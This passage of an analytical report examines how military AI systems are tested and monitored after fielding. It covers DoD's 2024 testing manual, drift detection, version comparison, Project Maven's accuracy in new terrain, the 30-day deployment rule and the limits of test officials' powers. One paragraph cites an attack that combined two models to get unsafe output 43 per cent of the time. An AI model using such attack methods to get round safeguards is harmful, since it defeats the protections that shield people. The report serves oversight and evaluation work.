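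Users find faults that testers miss because they fly more hours, in more places, and do things nobody planned. The squadrons that found the problems in 30R04 did useful work. But programmes can get much of this benefit before fielding, as the leading companies in GAO's review do.

Finding faults in service also improves a system only if someone records them. When an F-35's sensors or displays become unstable in flight, the pilot can reset them, though doing so in combat could have severe consequences. The aircraft's maintenance system doesn't log these resets automatically, and pilots have often left them out of their reports after landing. The initial operational test couldn't measure how much the instability reduced the aircraft's reliability. DOT&E recommended automatic recording in four successive annual reports. Until the programme follows that advice, hundreds of F-35s can fly for years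 without adding much to what engineers know about this well-known fault.

### When each side is right

Critics have the stronger case when a practical test before release would have found the fault. This was often true of the F-35, whose updates broke functions that had already worked. Critics are also right if the untested function can harm people outside the unit, or if commanders use it in battle without telling crews what testers left out. A good monitoring plan does not make up for either, because monitoring begins only after people are exposed.

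Defenders are right if the remaining doubt is about conditions that no test range or validated simulator can reproduce, and if the old system puts troops in more danger than the new one. Even then, the programme should start with few users, record failures automatically and let commanders return to the earlier version. The government should also withhold enough payment that the contractor loses money by leaving faults unrepaired.

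A product can meet these conditions for one use but not for another. It was reasonable to let pilots train on a few TR-3 aircraft with limited software, but the F-35 programme had no comparable justification for sending the first version of 30R04 to combat squadrons. The squadrons already had working software, and in January 2020 the programme could have delayed the release and kept testing.

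## The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI: what must happen after fielding

The September 2026 software instruction directs officials to monitor AI capabilities during operations but does not specify how. The operational testing office had already issued more detailed rules in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December and governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Under the manual, testing must keep pace with the development of the AI model and "must extend into operations and sustainment".

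### Duties in the manual

Most of the work after fielding depends on plans the programme writes beforehand. Under the manual, the programme manager must set the criteria that will trigger operational testing and performance reports once the system is in service. The test strategy must list the measures that testers will need to re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and threats change. It must also include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing. That plan would cover a drone unit's move from desert to forest, even if the AI model stayed the same.

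During service, the test organisations must record unexpected outcomes and make it possible to detect data drift quickly. They must also support monitoring of the fielded system, for example with automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

The manual sets no minimum level of performance, no deadline for a retest and no date after which old results stop counting. It also leaves the programme manager to set the criteria that trigger a retest, even though a retest would hurt the manager's budget and schedule. The operational testing office can object to weak criteria when it reviews a programme's test strategy, but it does this only for programmes under its oversight. The manual prescribes no consequence if a system meets a trigger and nobody runs the test.

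### Four kinds of dataset

The manual describes four datasets. Developers use a training dataset to teach the model and a validation dataset to adjust its settings. Developers and testers share a test dataset to assess the finished model. The fourth, an independent test dataset, has no examples in common with the others, and developers never see it. The operational testers hold it back with help from a "trusted agent", whom they and the programme manager appoint together.

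This would have prevented one of the problems in the drone example, where developers trained the April model on the recordings that testers had used to score it. The independent dataset must also represent operations, contain some conditions absent from training, and allow for faulty inputs. Testers could add pictures of snow, some of them synthetic, before any unit went north.

The independent dataset is meant to become more comprehensive over time, although the manual lists this only as something testing "may include". Adding new pictures also protects the dataset from overuse. Suppose developers submit 20 models that all find exactly 90 per cent of trucks, and testers score each on 400 trucks. Chance will typically move each score by about 1.5 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score nearly 93 per cent on average. Developers who keep that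 model are selecting for luck on that dataset, even if they never saw the pictures. On new pictures, the model's expected score would be 90 per cent.

A growing dataset makes scores harder to compare from month to month. Suppose a model correctly identifies trucks in 360 of 400 desert pictures. If testers add 200 snow pictures and the model gets 120 of them right, its score falls from 90 to 80 per cent even though the model hasn't changed. Testers can avoid this confusion by also running the old version on the enlarged dataset and by reporting desert and snow scores separately.

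### Related guidance and what the manual excludes

The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed the manual still in force in July 2026, with its original date and no amendments.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the truck detector does. It excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a strategy from how well it achieves a goal. The operational testing office intends to add them when test procedures mature. Until then, the general testing instruction still applies to these systems, but the manual's rules on datasets and monitoring do not.

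Seven months earlier, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) had announced four frameworks to help programmes decide what to put in a test strategy. According to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), one framework covers the model and its data, and another covers the model's reliability and security inside a larger system. The third covers whether the system helps people understand a situation and decide, and the fourth covers realistic missions against realistic adversaries. The manual deals with much the same levels, but its rules bind the test organisations, whereas the frameworks are advice.

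The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is also advice. The developmental testing office under Collins, who co-wrote the 2023 continuum paper, offers it as part of the guidance for putting the continuum into practice. Its most useful recommendation is to search for failures, using each test's result to choose the next test. Designed tests usually sample a few conditions, on the assumption that performance changes smoothly between them. But a machine-learning model can fail abruptly after a tiny change in its input, so its average score is a poor guide to its worst behaviour. If a system keeps learning in service, testers must recheck its worst cases as well as its average performance.

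The guidebook discusses generative AI only briefly, calls testing it a discipline "in its infancy", and leaves the subject to later editions. It also announces a separate guidebook on autonomous systems. Autonomy means delegating a task to a machine, and AI is only one way to build such a machine. An existing directive requires a review of autonomous weapons before fielding. At that review, developers must show, among other things, that they can reprogram the weapon in time to correct it.

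### Recording, labelling and watching for drift

All these rules depend on being able to measure how a fielded model is performing. The drone unit's first difficulty is that a two-hour flight, at 30 pictures a second, produces 216,000 pictures, too many to send over a field radio or label by hand. The drone can save one picture in 1,000 at random, or about 216, along with every picture in which the model marked a truck. To estimate how many trucks the model missed, analysts label the random pictures without seeing its marks. They can find only trucks visible in the pictures, so they would still need another sensor to find those under dense branches.

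If analysts take three weeks to label each mission's data and the unit flies 40 missions a week, it will fly about 120 missions in the forest before anyone has a score for the first. If a new model arrives every month, the first score for each version will come about a week before its replacement.

Drift detection can give an earlier warning because it needs no labels. Suppose the model gives each mark a confidence score, and 10 per cent of marks in the desert scored below 0.6. In the forest, 150 of the first 500 marks score below 0.6. At the desert rate, the expected number would be 50, give or take 7, so software can raise an alarm within days.

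The alarm shows that the pictures have changed, but not whether accuracy has fallen. Fresh snow might alter every picture without reducing accuracy, and the model might confidently mark a well-made decoy as a truck without setting off an alarm. An alarm is a good reason to label that week's pictures first and to warn crews, but only the labels can show how many trucks the model now misses.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

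Before switching to a new model, engineers can run it alongside the old one on live video, which is often called shadow running. Crews see only the old model's marks, while a computer records both models' marks. To find out which version is better, analysts need to label only the pictures on which the two disagree, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Analysts must also label a sample of the remaining pictures if they want to know how good either version is.

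Shadow running does not test how crews will react to the new marks. It also works poorly when the model's output affects what happens next. If the old model's marks determine where the drone flies, the test leaves out other places the new model's marks would have sent it.

Suppose testers compare two versions on the same 1,000 labelled images.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
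| Old version right | 855 | 25 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 80 |

The old version makes 120 errors and the new one 105. It has fixed 40 errors and added 25. If the versions were equally accurate, each of the 65 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 225/65 ≈ 3.46.

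If the two versions were equally good, the statistic would exceed the usual threshold of 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time and reach 3.46 about 6 per cent of the time. The tester therefore can't claim, at the usual standard, that the new version is more accurate.

The tester also cannot conclude that the two versions are equally good. The new version's advantage is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.1 points worse to 3.1 points better. If officials had decided beforehand to accept a new version that was at most one point worse, this result would meet their condition for images like these. Because the same data can rule out a substantial loss without proving an improvement, officials need to decide which of the two they are testing for before testers look at the results.

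Testing both versions on the same images makes the comparison much more precise. If testers had found the same error totals on two separate sets of 1,000 images, the uncertainty in the difference would have been about 1.4 points instead of 0.8.

McNemar's test also counts all errors equally. If the 40 corrected errors were false alarms on farm vehicles and 20 of the 25 new ones were missed rocket launchers, a commander might sensibly reject the new version even if it had passed the test. Testers should therefore look at the 25 images with new errors.

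A regression test can check that a retrained model still handles the most important cases, but the usual software rule that every old test must still pass is too strict. The manual notes that training twice on the same data can produce different models. Suppose testers keep 200 vital images that the old version gets right, and the retrained version has a 1 per cent chance of getting each one wrong. An acceptable new version would then get all 200 right only about 13 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Testers could allow a few new errors and require a person to examine each one, while allowing none on the handful of images where a mistake would be intolerable.

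### Triggers and rollback

The drone's programme manager might order a retest after any retraining, a move to new terrain or the appearance of a new type of enemy vehicle. These triggers are simple because people can see when they occur. A trigger based on performance has to allow for chance variation in the results.

Suppose analysts label 100 trucks a month and call for a retest if the model has found fewer than 85 of them. A model that still finds 90 per cent would set off a false alarm in about 4 per cent of months, which amounts to about a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year. A model that had fallen to 80 per cent would have about an 87 per cent chance of setting off the alarm in any given month. A higher threshold would catch the decline sooner but cause more unnecessary tests. The programme needs money and testers to handle false alarms, or officials will learn to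 ignore the alarm.

The manual's "safer modes" are useful where no earlier version would do better. In the forest, the drone could stop marking trucks and show plain video until testers had measured the miss rate. Crews would need to practise searching without the marks, and testers would need to check how well they did. Otherwise the unit would fall back on a method nobody had tested recently.

### Evidence that ages without an update

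These methods work best when somebody knows that the system or its surroundings have changed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines agentic systems, in which such changes may go unnoticed. An agentic system pursues a goal through many steps, choosing its own tools and sources of information, and it may remember what it did before. In command and control, it might maintain a map of enemy ships or propose plans to a headquarters.

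In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Agents of this kind generally run on large language models, so the manual, which excludes generative AI, would not cover them.

Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices and argued that agentic systems weaken all of them.

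| Assumption behind the tests | Why an agentic system weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | The system puts together new sequences of actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The system decides which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | It can grow after deployment |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | An early difference affects every later step |
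| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without an update |
| The objective stays fixed | The system reorders its priorities |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Each agent acts on what other agents produce |
| A person can supervise the system | It may be too fast or opaque to follow |

The fifth assumption matters most for evaluation after fielding. In one of the paper's scenarios, a system keeps a map of ships up to date as officers relieve one another on watch. It carries forward both reported sightings and its own inferences from them, without distinguishing between the two. Its accumulated memory changes its behavior, so the test results gradually become outdated. Because the software version stays the same, a rule that requires retesting after a declared change never applies. Engineers could freeze the memory, but then the next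 officer would lose the continuity the system is meant to provide.

One remedy the paper discusses is a frozen twin, a copy of the system exactly as officials approved it. Engineers periodically give the twin a sample of real inputs and compare its answers with those of the fielded system. They first need to know how much the answers vary by chance. In an invented example, two runs of the twin disagree on 8 per cent of inputs. On 200 inputs, the fielded system should then differ from the twin about 16 times, give or take 4, if its memory has had no effect. If it differs 30 times, chance is an unlikely explanation. Engineers can remove items from the memory and repeat the runs to find which ones caused the difference. People still have to judge whether the system has adapted sensibly or gone wrong.

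The twin also provides a fixed reference that makes gradual change visible. An alarm that adjusts to recent behaviour, for example by comparing each month only with the month before, may never detect a slow decline.

Agents that work together need to be tested as a group. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. Neither was a military system, but the result supports the paper's advice to reopen the approval of the whole group when someone adds an agent.

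Because some evidence can come only from use, Richard and colleagues conclude that the decision to field such a system becomes "a continuing act". Officials would approve it for a limited role, state the conditions under which the approval expires, and name someone to take responsibility for each remaining uncertainty. This would fill a gap in the manual, which calls for triggers but lets an approval stand indefinitely if none is met. Richard and colleagues give no figure for how much change should lead to a retest or withdrawal, and they list this among the main unsolved problems.

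Richard and colleagues also tested no systems. Their argument rests on public documents and reasoning about how agents work, and classified programmes may already have better methods. The paper leaves out conventional machine learning too, so it is not evidence that the manual's approach fails for a truck detector.

### A register with expiry dates

*R-BED* (Srivastava, November 2026) turns the idea of expiring evidence into a record that officials could keep. It proposes a general method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The method isn't specific to weapons, and the worked example is an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds.

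The "Evidence Validity Register" has an entry for each piece of evidence behind a decision. The entry identifies the claim, the test, the exact configuration tested, the conditions, the date and the owner. It gives a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. It also lists the components the evidence depends on and classes each as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, a table determines what happens to the evidence.

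| Size of the change | To a critical component | To a relevant component | To a peripheral component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for a new decision until testers repeat the test, though it can support the existing approval until a stated deadline. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim at all, whereas a Bayesian analysis can still give old results a reduced weight.

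Suppose the drone's developers retrain its model and officials class this as a major change. The measured detection rate depends critically on the model, so it becomes invalid. The evidence on how crews use the marks depends on the model less directly, and testers must repeat that test. The radio test doesn't depend on the model, so its result remains valid. A careful tester would make much the same judgement, but the register makes it automatically and records it.

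The move to the forest is harder to handle because the table covers only changes in components, and terrain isn't a component. The programme would have to list new terrain as a separate trigger in the entry, or wait for the evidence to expire. An agent's memory is on Srivastava's list of components, but someone still has to notice that it has changed. An expiry date is a useful backstop in both cases because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the change.

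The register can also fail because testers leave something out. For example, if they forget to record that the crew evidence depends on the model, that evidence will still be wrongly marked as valid after the model is retrained. Small changes can also escape review. Twelve monthly patches to a "relevant" component would never prompt one, although together they might amount to a major change. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and advises organisations to set their own limit on accumulated changes.

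No part of R-BED has been through an independent trial. Software checks cover some of the core rules, such as the requirement that every approval have a named authoriser and an expiry date, but they show only that the code follows the specification. The register is a proposal with a demonstration script. Srivastava has released no software for the scheme that ranks what to monitor by the harm a failure could cause, and its claimed advantage over monitoring the most frequent failures is untested. No one has run any of the seven studies planned to validate R-BED. One would measure whether teams can manage the work of keeping the records, a serious question for a programme with dozens of models and monthly releases.

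Unlike a refund agent, the drone's model could reach its expiry date in the middle of a battle, when withdrawing it could endanger the troops who rely on it. R-BED permits exceptions if someone records the reason, the approver and a new expiry date, but an exception doesn't change the status of the evidence. A commander could keep using the model for another two weeks, and the record would still show its detection rate in the forest as unknown.

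## Maven and the 30-day rule: AI models updated during operations

Project Maven was the Pentagon's first attempt to use deep learning in a combat theatre. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set it up in April 2017 to help analysts who could not keep up with drone video. The team sent its software to a war zone within eight months and improved it there.

### Six updates in eight days

According to Allen (2017), experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow, data-rich problem where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. The Maven team chose to label people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. It trained the first models on more than 150,000 hand-labelled images, and analysts tried unfinished versions and reported problems to the developers.

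Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes Maven's first deployment, with a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. A few days into the trial, the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. The team updated it six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80 per cent. The developers had trained it on thousands of hours of older video from the Middle East, but the new site looked different. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said that a site might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, so the first five days of any deployment were important for refining the model.

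Supporters of continuous evaluation hope for this kind of quick correction, but the two percentages are weak evidence of how good the software became. "Correct" could mean the share of the model's marks that were right or the share of objects it found. Analysts also corrected the model's mistakes to train it, and if the team then tested it on the same video, part of the gain came from memorizing that video.

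Six updates in eight days also left little time to judge each one. If analysts had checked 100 objects after every update, the overall rise from 60 to 80 per cent would have been about three times its sampling error, enough to be confident that it was real. But the average gain per update was only about three points, and the sampling error in comparing two successive versions would have been more than six points, so one of the updates could have made the model worse without anyone noticing.

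### Snow, jungle and wrecked tanks

The models made far more errors in later deployments to unfamiliar places. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, reports that their success rate was 70 per cent in Afghanistan but 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. According to Bloomberg figures repeated by the Kyiv Independent, soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, but Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. The comparison would be more useful with a figure for soldiers in snow, since snow makes it harder for them to see too.

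These figures show that the hypothetical drone unit's move from desert to snowy forest poses a realistic problem. They don't measure the performance of today's detectors, which developers have had years to retrain.

An evaluator needs few labels to detect a fall in accuracy as large as the one in the Philippines. Suppose the evaluator checks 20 sightings and raises an alarm if the model got nine or fewer right. A model whose accuracy had dropped to 30 per cent would set off the alarm about 95 per cent of the time, and one still at 70 per cent would do so less than 2 per cent of the time. It is harder to find someone who knows independently what was in those 20 places.

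### The Maven Smart System

Maven's detectors became part of a larger product, the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. It collects data from many sensors, lets soldiers choose which detection models to run, and passes proposed targets up the chain of command for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version with at least 21 companies, in a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and release.

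The corps matched this cycle to a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which started with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Testers and evaluators took part, and the exercises served as operational tests. An important advantage of these tests was that the organisers of an exercise can know what is at each location, which combat records often don't show. At one point, soldiers noticed that a model was getting worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it.

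The corps's commander judged progress by how efficiently the team handled targets. With about 20 people, the team matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had used more than 2,000. Army leaders then hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people did that, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Efficiency does not show how many of the decisions were right, and people working at that speed would have little time to check them.

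### The Iran campaign

By 2026 every US military command used the Maven Smart System, according to The Wire China. In Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, US Central Command used it with Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic.

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That fits an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of 300 to 500 targets a day after the first three weeks (Al-Monitor, 2026).

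It is less clear how many of these targets the software proposed. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Maven and Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, citing the Washington Post. But according to The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), the Post's article gives 1,000 as the number of targets struck. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a passage crediting Maven with suggesting "hundreds of targets". Manson's figures are for the system's capacity, which she told GZERO Media (2026) was about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them.

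None of these numbers measures accuracy. To measure it, evaluators would have to compare a random sample of the software's suggestions, including those officers rejected, with independent evidence of what was at each location. Al-Monitor cites media reports that the first day's targets included a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex. An evaluator would want to know whether the software suggested that building, how old the data on it were, and who checked them.

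The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed in the war. The Pentagon has not published error rates for Maven in Iran or for Claude when used inside Maven, or the share of suggestions that officers rejected. Manson warns that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to check what the system gives them.

### The 30-day rule and the waiver board

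On 9 January 2026, weeks before the campaign, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy as a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. It orders the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to agree on a delivery schedule with AI companies that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release".

The order requires the office to make it possible to deploy new frontier models within 30 days, and to treat this as a primary criterion when buying models. That is a little looser than a duty to adopt every new model within 30 days, which is how commentators usually describe it. Still, the order sets a deadline for deployment but no minimum amount of testing beforehand, and it has no provision for a model that isn't ready on day 30.

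The strategy also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Test and evaluation is on its list of areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. That could mean making testing easier or dropping tests that cause delays. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. In a January speech reported by Air University, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

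The board cannot waive the law that requires an initial operational test before a major weapon goes into full production. The 2024 manual on testing AI is only a departmental rule, so the board appears able to waive its requirements for independent test data and monitoring plans. It wouldn't need to waive them for language models, because the manual excludes generative AI.

The board answers to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees developmental testing. The CDAO has answered to the same official since August 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). One person therefore oversees the office that has to deploy models quickly, the policy for testing them during development, and the board that can set testing rules aside.

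In practice, the Pentagon has sometimes moved much more slowly. In January, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) mentioned that the department planned to bring xAI's model Grok onto its networks. On 31 August, officials announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined its generative AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). This delay did not in itself break the rule, because the 30 days run from a model's release. Updating a model already in use may also be quicker than adding one from a new company.

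### The June memorandum, NSPM-11

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay" and gives agencies 120 days to speed up their purchasing. It contains no one-month deadline for deploying new models, although Kane and Chaudhry write that it does. The 30-day target comes only from the January strategy.

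The memorandum is more specific about assurance than the strategy is. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each term. Controllability is "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when necessary. Read literally, this requires agencies to monitor the results of every AI system they adopt. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended conditions, which Maven's detectors failed to do in the Philippines.

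Agencies must also ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise, a company that hosts its own model could change it overnight, and evaluators would unknowingly add the new version's results to the old version's record.

Under the memorandum, the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, including systems already in service. Two White House officials review the methods before any publication. The Pentagon had a deployment target almost nine months before its standard test methods were due. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum doesn't make any office responsible for assurance or direct any money to it. Their objection is fair for assurance as a whole, although the memorandum does name the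 officials who must produce the test methods. It also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

### What testers can do in 30 days

Richard and colleagues distinguish between the model, the agent (the model together with its memory and tools) and the deployed system, which includes other agents and human operators. Thirty days is enough to learn a good deal about a model. Suppose evaluators have 2,000 old intelligence cases with established answers. A computer can run a new language model on all of them in a day, and ten analysts can judge the answers in a week if each judges 40 a day. Because the previous model answered the same cases, the evaluators can see which answers have become worse. They also have time to attack the model with misleading inputs and to check its connections to other software.

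Rare errors are much harder to rule out. If the model makes no serious error in the 2,000 cases, the rule of three puts its true error rate below 0.15 per cent. At 5,000 targets a day, people might still have to catch seven or eight serious errors daily. To show that the rate is below one in 5,000, the evaluators would need 15,000 cases without a serious error. The analysts would take more than 37 days to judge them. The Pentagon could hire more analysts, but it would also have to find 15,000 cases with known answers.

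A model's test results can also be a poor predictor of how well an agent built on it will perform. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent. An agent that takes 20 steps will complete only 82 per cent of its tasks without an error (0.99²⁰). Testers can run whole tasks in a simulator, but the agent may later use sources and tools that the simulator didn't include.

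The deployed system is the hardest to test within 30 days. If the army holds a large exercise every 90 days, as in the Scarlet Dragon cycle, a model released on a random date has a one-in-three chance of being used in one within 30 days. Officers' habits also take longer than a month to form. A staff that checks every coordinate in the first week may check only one in ten after three months of correct answers. No test can show how an enemy will try to deceive the system after watching it work.

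Testers also have more models to evaluate. On 1 May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, Kane and Chaudhry report. If four of the eight each release a new model every three months, testers will receive one about every 23 days, so each 30-day evaluation will overlap with the next. Experience with Claude in Maven would help only to a limited extent with another company's model, which may fail on different cases.

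### Agent Network and monitoring in service

The January strategy lists Agent Network as the second of seven "pace-setting projects" and describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reported its launch on 26 June. The project aims to give commanders new target options "within seconds", according to *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026), which also reports continuing concerns about the governance of such agents.

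To keep its promise of rigorous testing throughout development and fielding, the department would have to collect at least the following once commanders start using the agents.

| What to record in service | Why tests before fielding can't supply it |
|---|---|
| The model version, sources and tools behind each recommendation | Agents choose sources and tools as they work |
| A random sample of recommendations, checked against independent evidence | The theatre and the enemy differ from those in the test |
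| Answers to a fixed set of cases, repeated every week | An agent's memory can change its behaviour without an update |
| Which recommendations officers accept, change or reject, and how long they take | Trust grows or fades with use |

If officers accept 70 per cent of the agents' recommendations in one month and 95 per cent three months later, the agents may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking. Evaluators could find out which by planting errors during exercises. If officers catch 18 of 20 planted errors in the first exercise and 11 of 20 in the next, they have probably become less careful.

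The Pentagon has published no test results for Agent Network or for models deployed under the 30-day rule. As far as is publicly known, it has not published a list of the requirements that the board has waived either. The strategy required initial demonstrations of all seven projects within six months, by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed this deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status, although it had announced Agent Network two weeks earlier.

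### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that forces should not use models that are "months or years old". The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for putting AI in operators' hands, gathering feedback within days, and updating the software faster than an enemy can adapt.

This argument has some merit. While a new model waits for testing, people keep using an older one that may make more mistakes, and Maven's team could not have learned in a laboratory everything it learned in its first week with the ScanEagle. But the team had deliberately chosen a task in which a mistake would do little harm. When software proposes targets, a mistake can kill people before anyone corrects it, so early fielding can be criticised as testing on civilians as well as troops. The 30-day target is the same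 for a model that summarises paperwork and one that ranks targets.

The strategy also doesn't estimate either of the risks it compares. It requires officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and its effect on missions. A model that gave wrong answers quickly and convincingly could do well on the first two measures, and the strategy doesn't define mission effect.

Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of old barriers long overdue, and they agree that testing a system once and then using it forever no longer makes sense for models that change constantly. But they argue that the Pentagon has not built up the staff, test facilities and policies to evaluate what it adopts. They warn that officers will defer too readily to software that gives fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. They also argue that a rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because troops will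 learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, and will work around it. Both can happen if users trust a model too much until its first serious mistake and too little afterward.

They cite 2025 results from a benchmark called HalluLens, on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those results are now dated because developers have since replaced the models tested. Hegseth could cite the same results as a reason to update quickly. Either way, an official deciding about Maven needs the current model's error rate on Maven's own tasks.

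### GAO's survey of ten AI uses

GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including the armed services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one AI use each, such as automatic target recognition or agentic AI. Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Six had identified risks in operational use. Four said none of their system's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for "Responsible AI", which include real-time monitoring.

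The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it describes the department before the 30-day rule. The ten uses surveyed can't represent the 378 the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, and GAO did not claim they do. An answer of "don't know" is not a refusal to monitor, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the seven positive answers express only an intention to monitor, and under the 2024 manual a programme should plan its monitoring before fielding.

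Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) recounts practical obstacles that some respondents described. The Marine Corps reported that the tools for checking AI against the principles were not available on classified networks. The Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. An evaluator can still test a closed model by its answers, but can't examine the training data to see which conditions it doesn't cover.

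The CDAO division that supports this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest during a reorganisation. The individual services do most of the work of monitoring the 378 systems. But the council through which they share their experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four Pentagon organisations, including the Joint Staff and the Air Force, said they had problems in that period that collaboration would have helped with.

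GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the principles come from a memo and are not a binding instruction.

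## US law and offices since 2025: who can judge or withdraw a fielded system

An evaluator who finds that a fielded model has got worse needs someone with legal power to act on the finding. In the United States, several officials each hold part of that power. The operational testing office is the most independent judge of the evidence but has very little power over a weapon already in full production.

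### What the operational testing office may approve, see and report

Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, one of two statutes that define the office's powers, gives it control over the operational tests of major programmes. Testing can't begin until the director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The director also decides how many copies of a new major system the programme must buy for testing. The Pentagon must wait for the director's report before making the final decision on full production.

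The current text of Section 139, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, lets the director see any Pentagon record the director considers necessary for the job, including the data behind simulations. The director may also send observers to any operational test and take concerns directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. Congress must receive an annual report by 31 January.

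These powers are much stronger over tests than over use in service. Section 139 defines operational test and evaluation as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions" and the evaluation of its results. The drone unit's records from the forest don't fit that definition, because nobody set up the flights as a test. The director could probably still obtain the records by arguing that they were needed to judge an earlier test or plan the next one. But the services don't have to send the director anything beyond test results and related studies, and the director doesn't have to ask for more.

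The director can also designate any acquisition programme as a major one, whatever it costs, and the rules on plan approval and reporting then apply to it. A director worried about a cheap AI system could therefore bring it under oversight without a new law, but one who was short of staff or less worried could leave it out.

The power to delay full production applies only once. When developers retrain the model in drones the army already owns, the full-production decision has already been made, and a software product may never have had one. Officials told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that the office has no enforcement mechanism and can't legally shut anything down. It can warn the Secretary and Congress, and Congress can withhold money. If the Pentagon fields a system before the full-production decision, the office must also send them a report.

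### Who can act on a bad result

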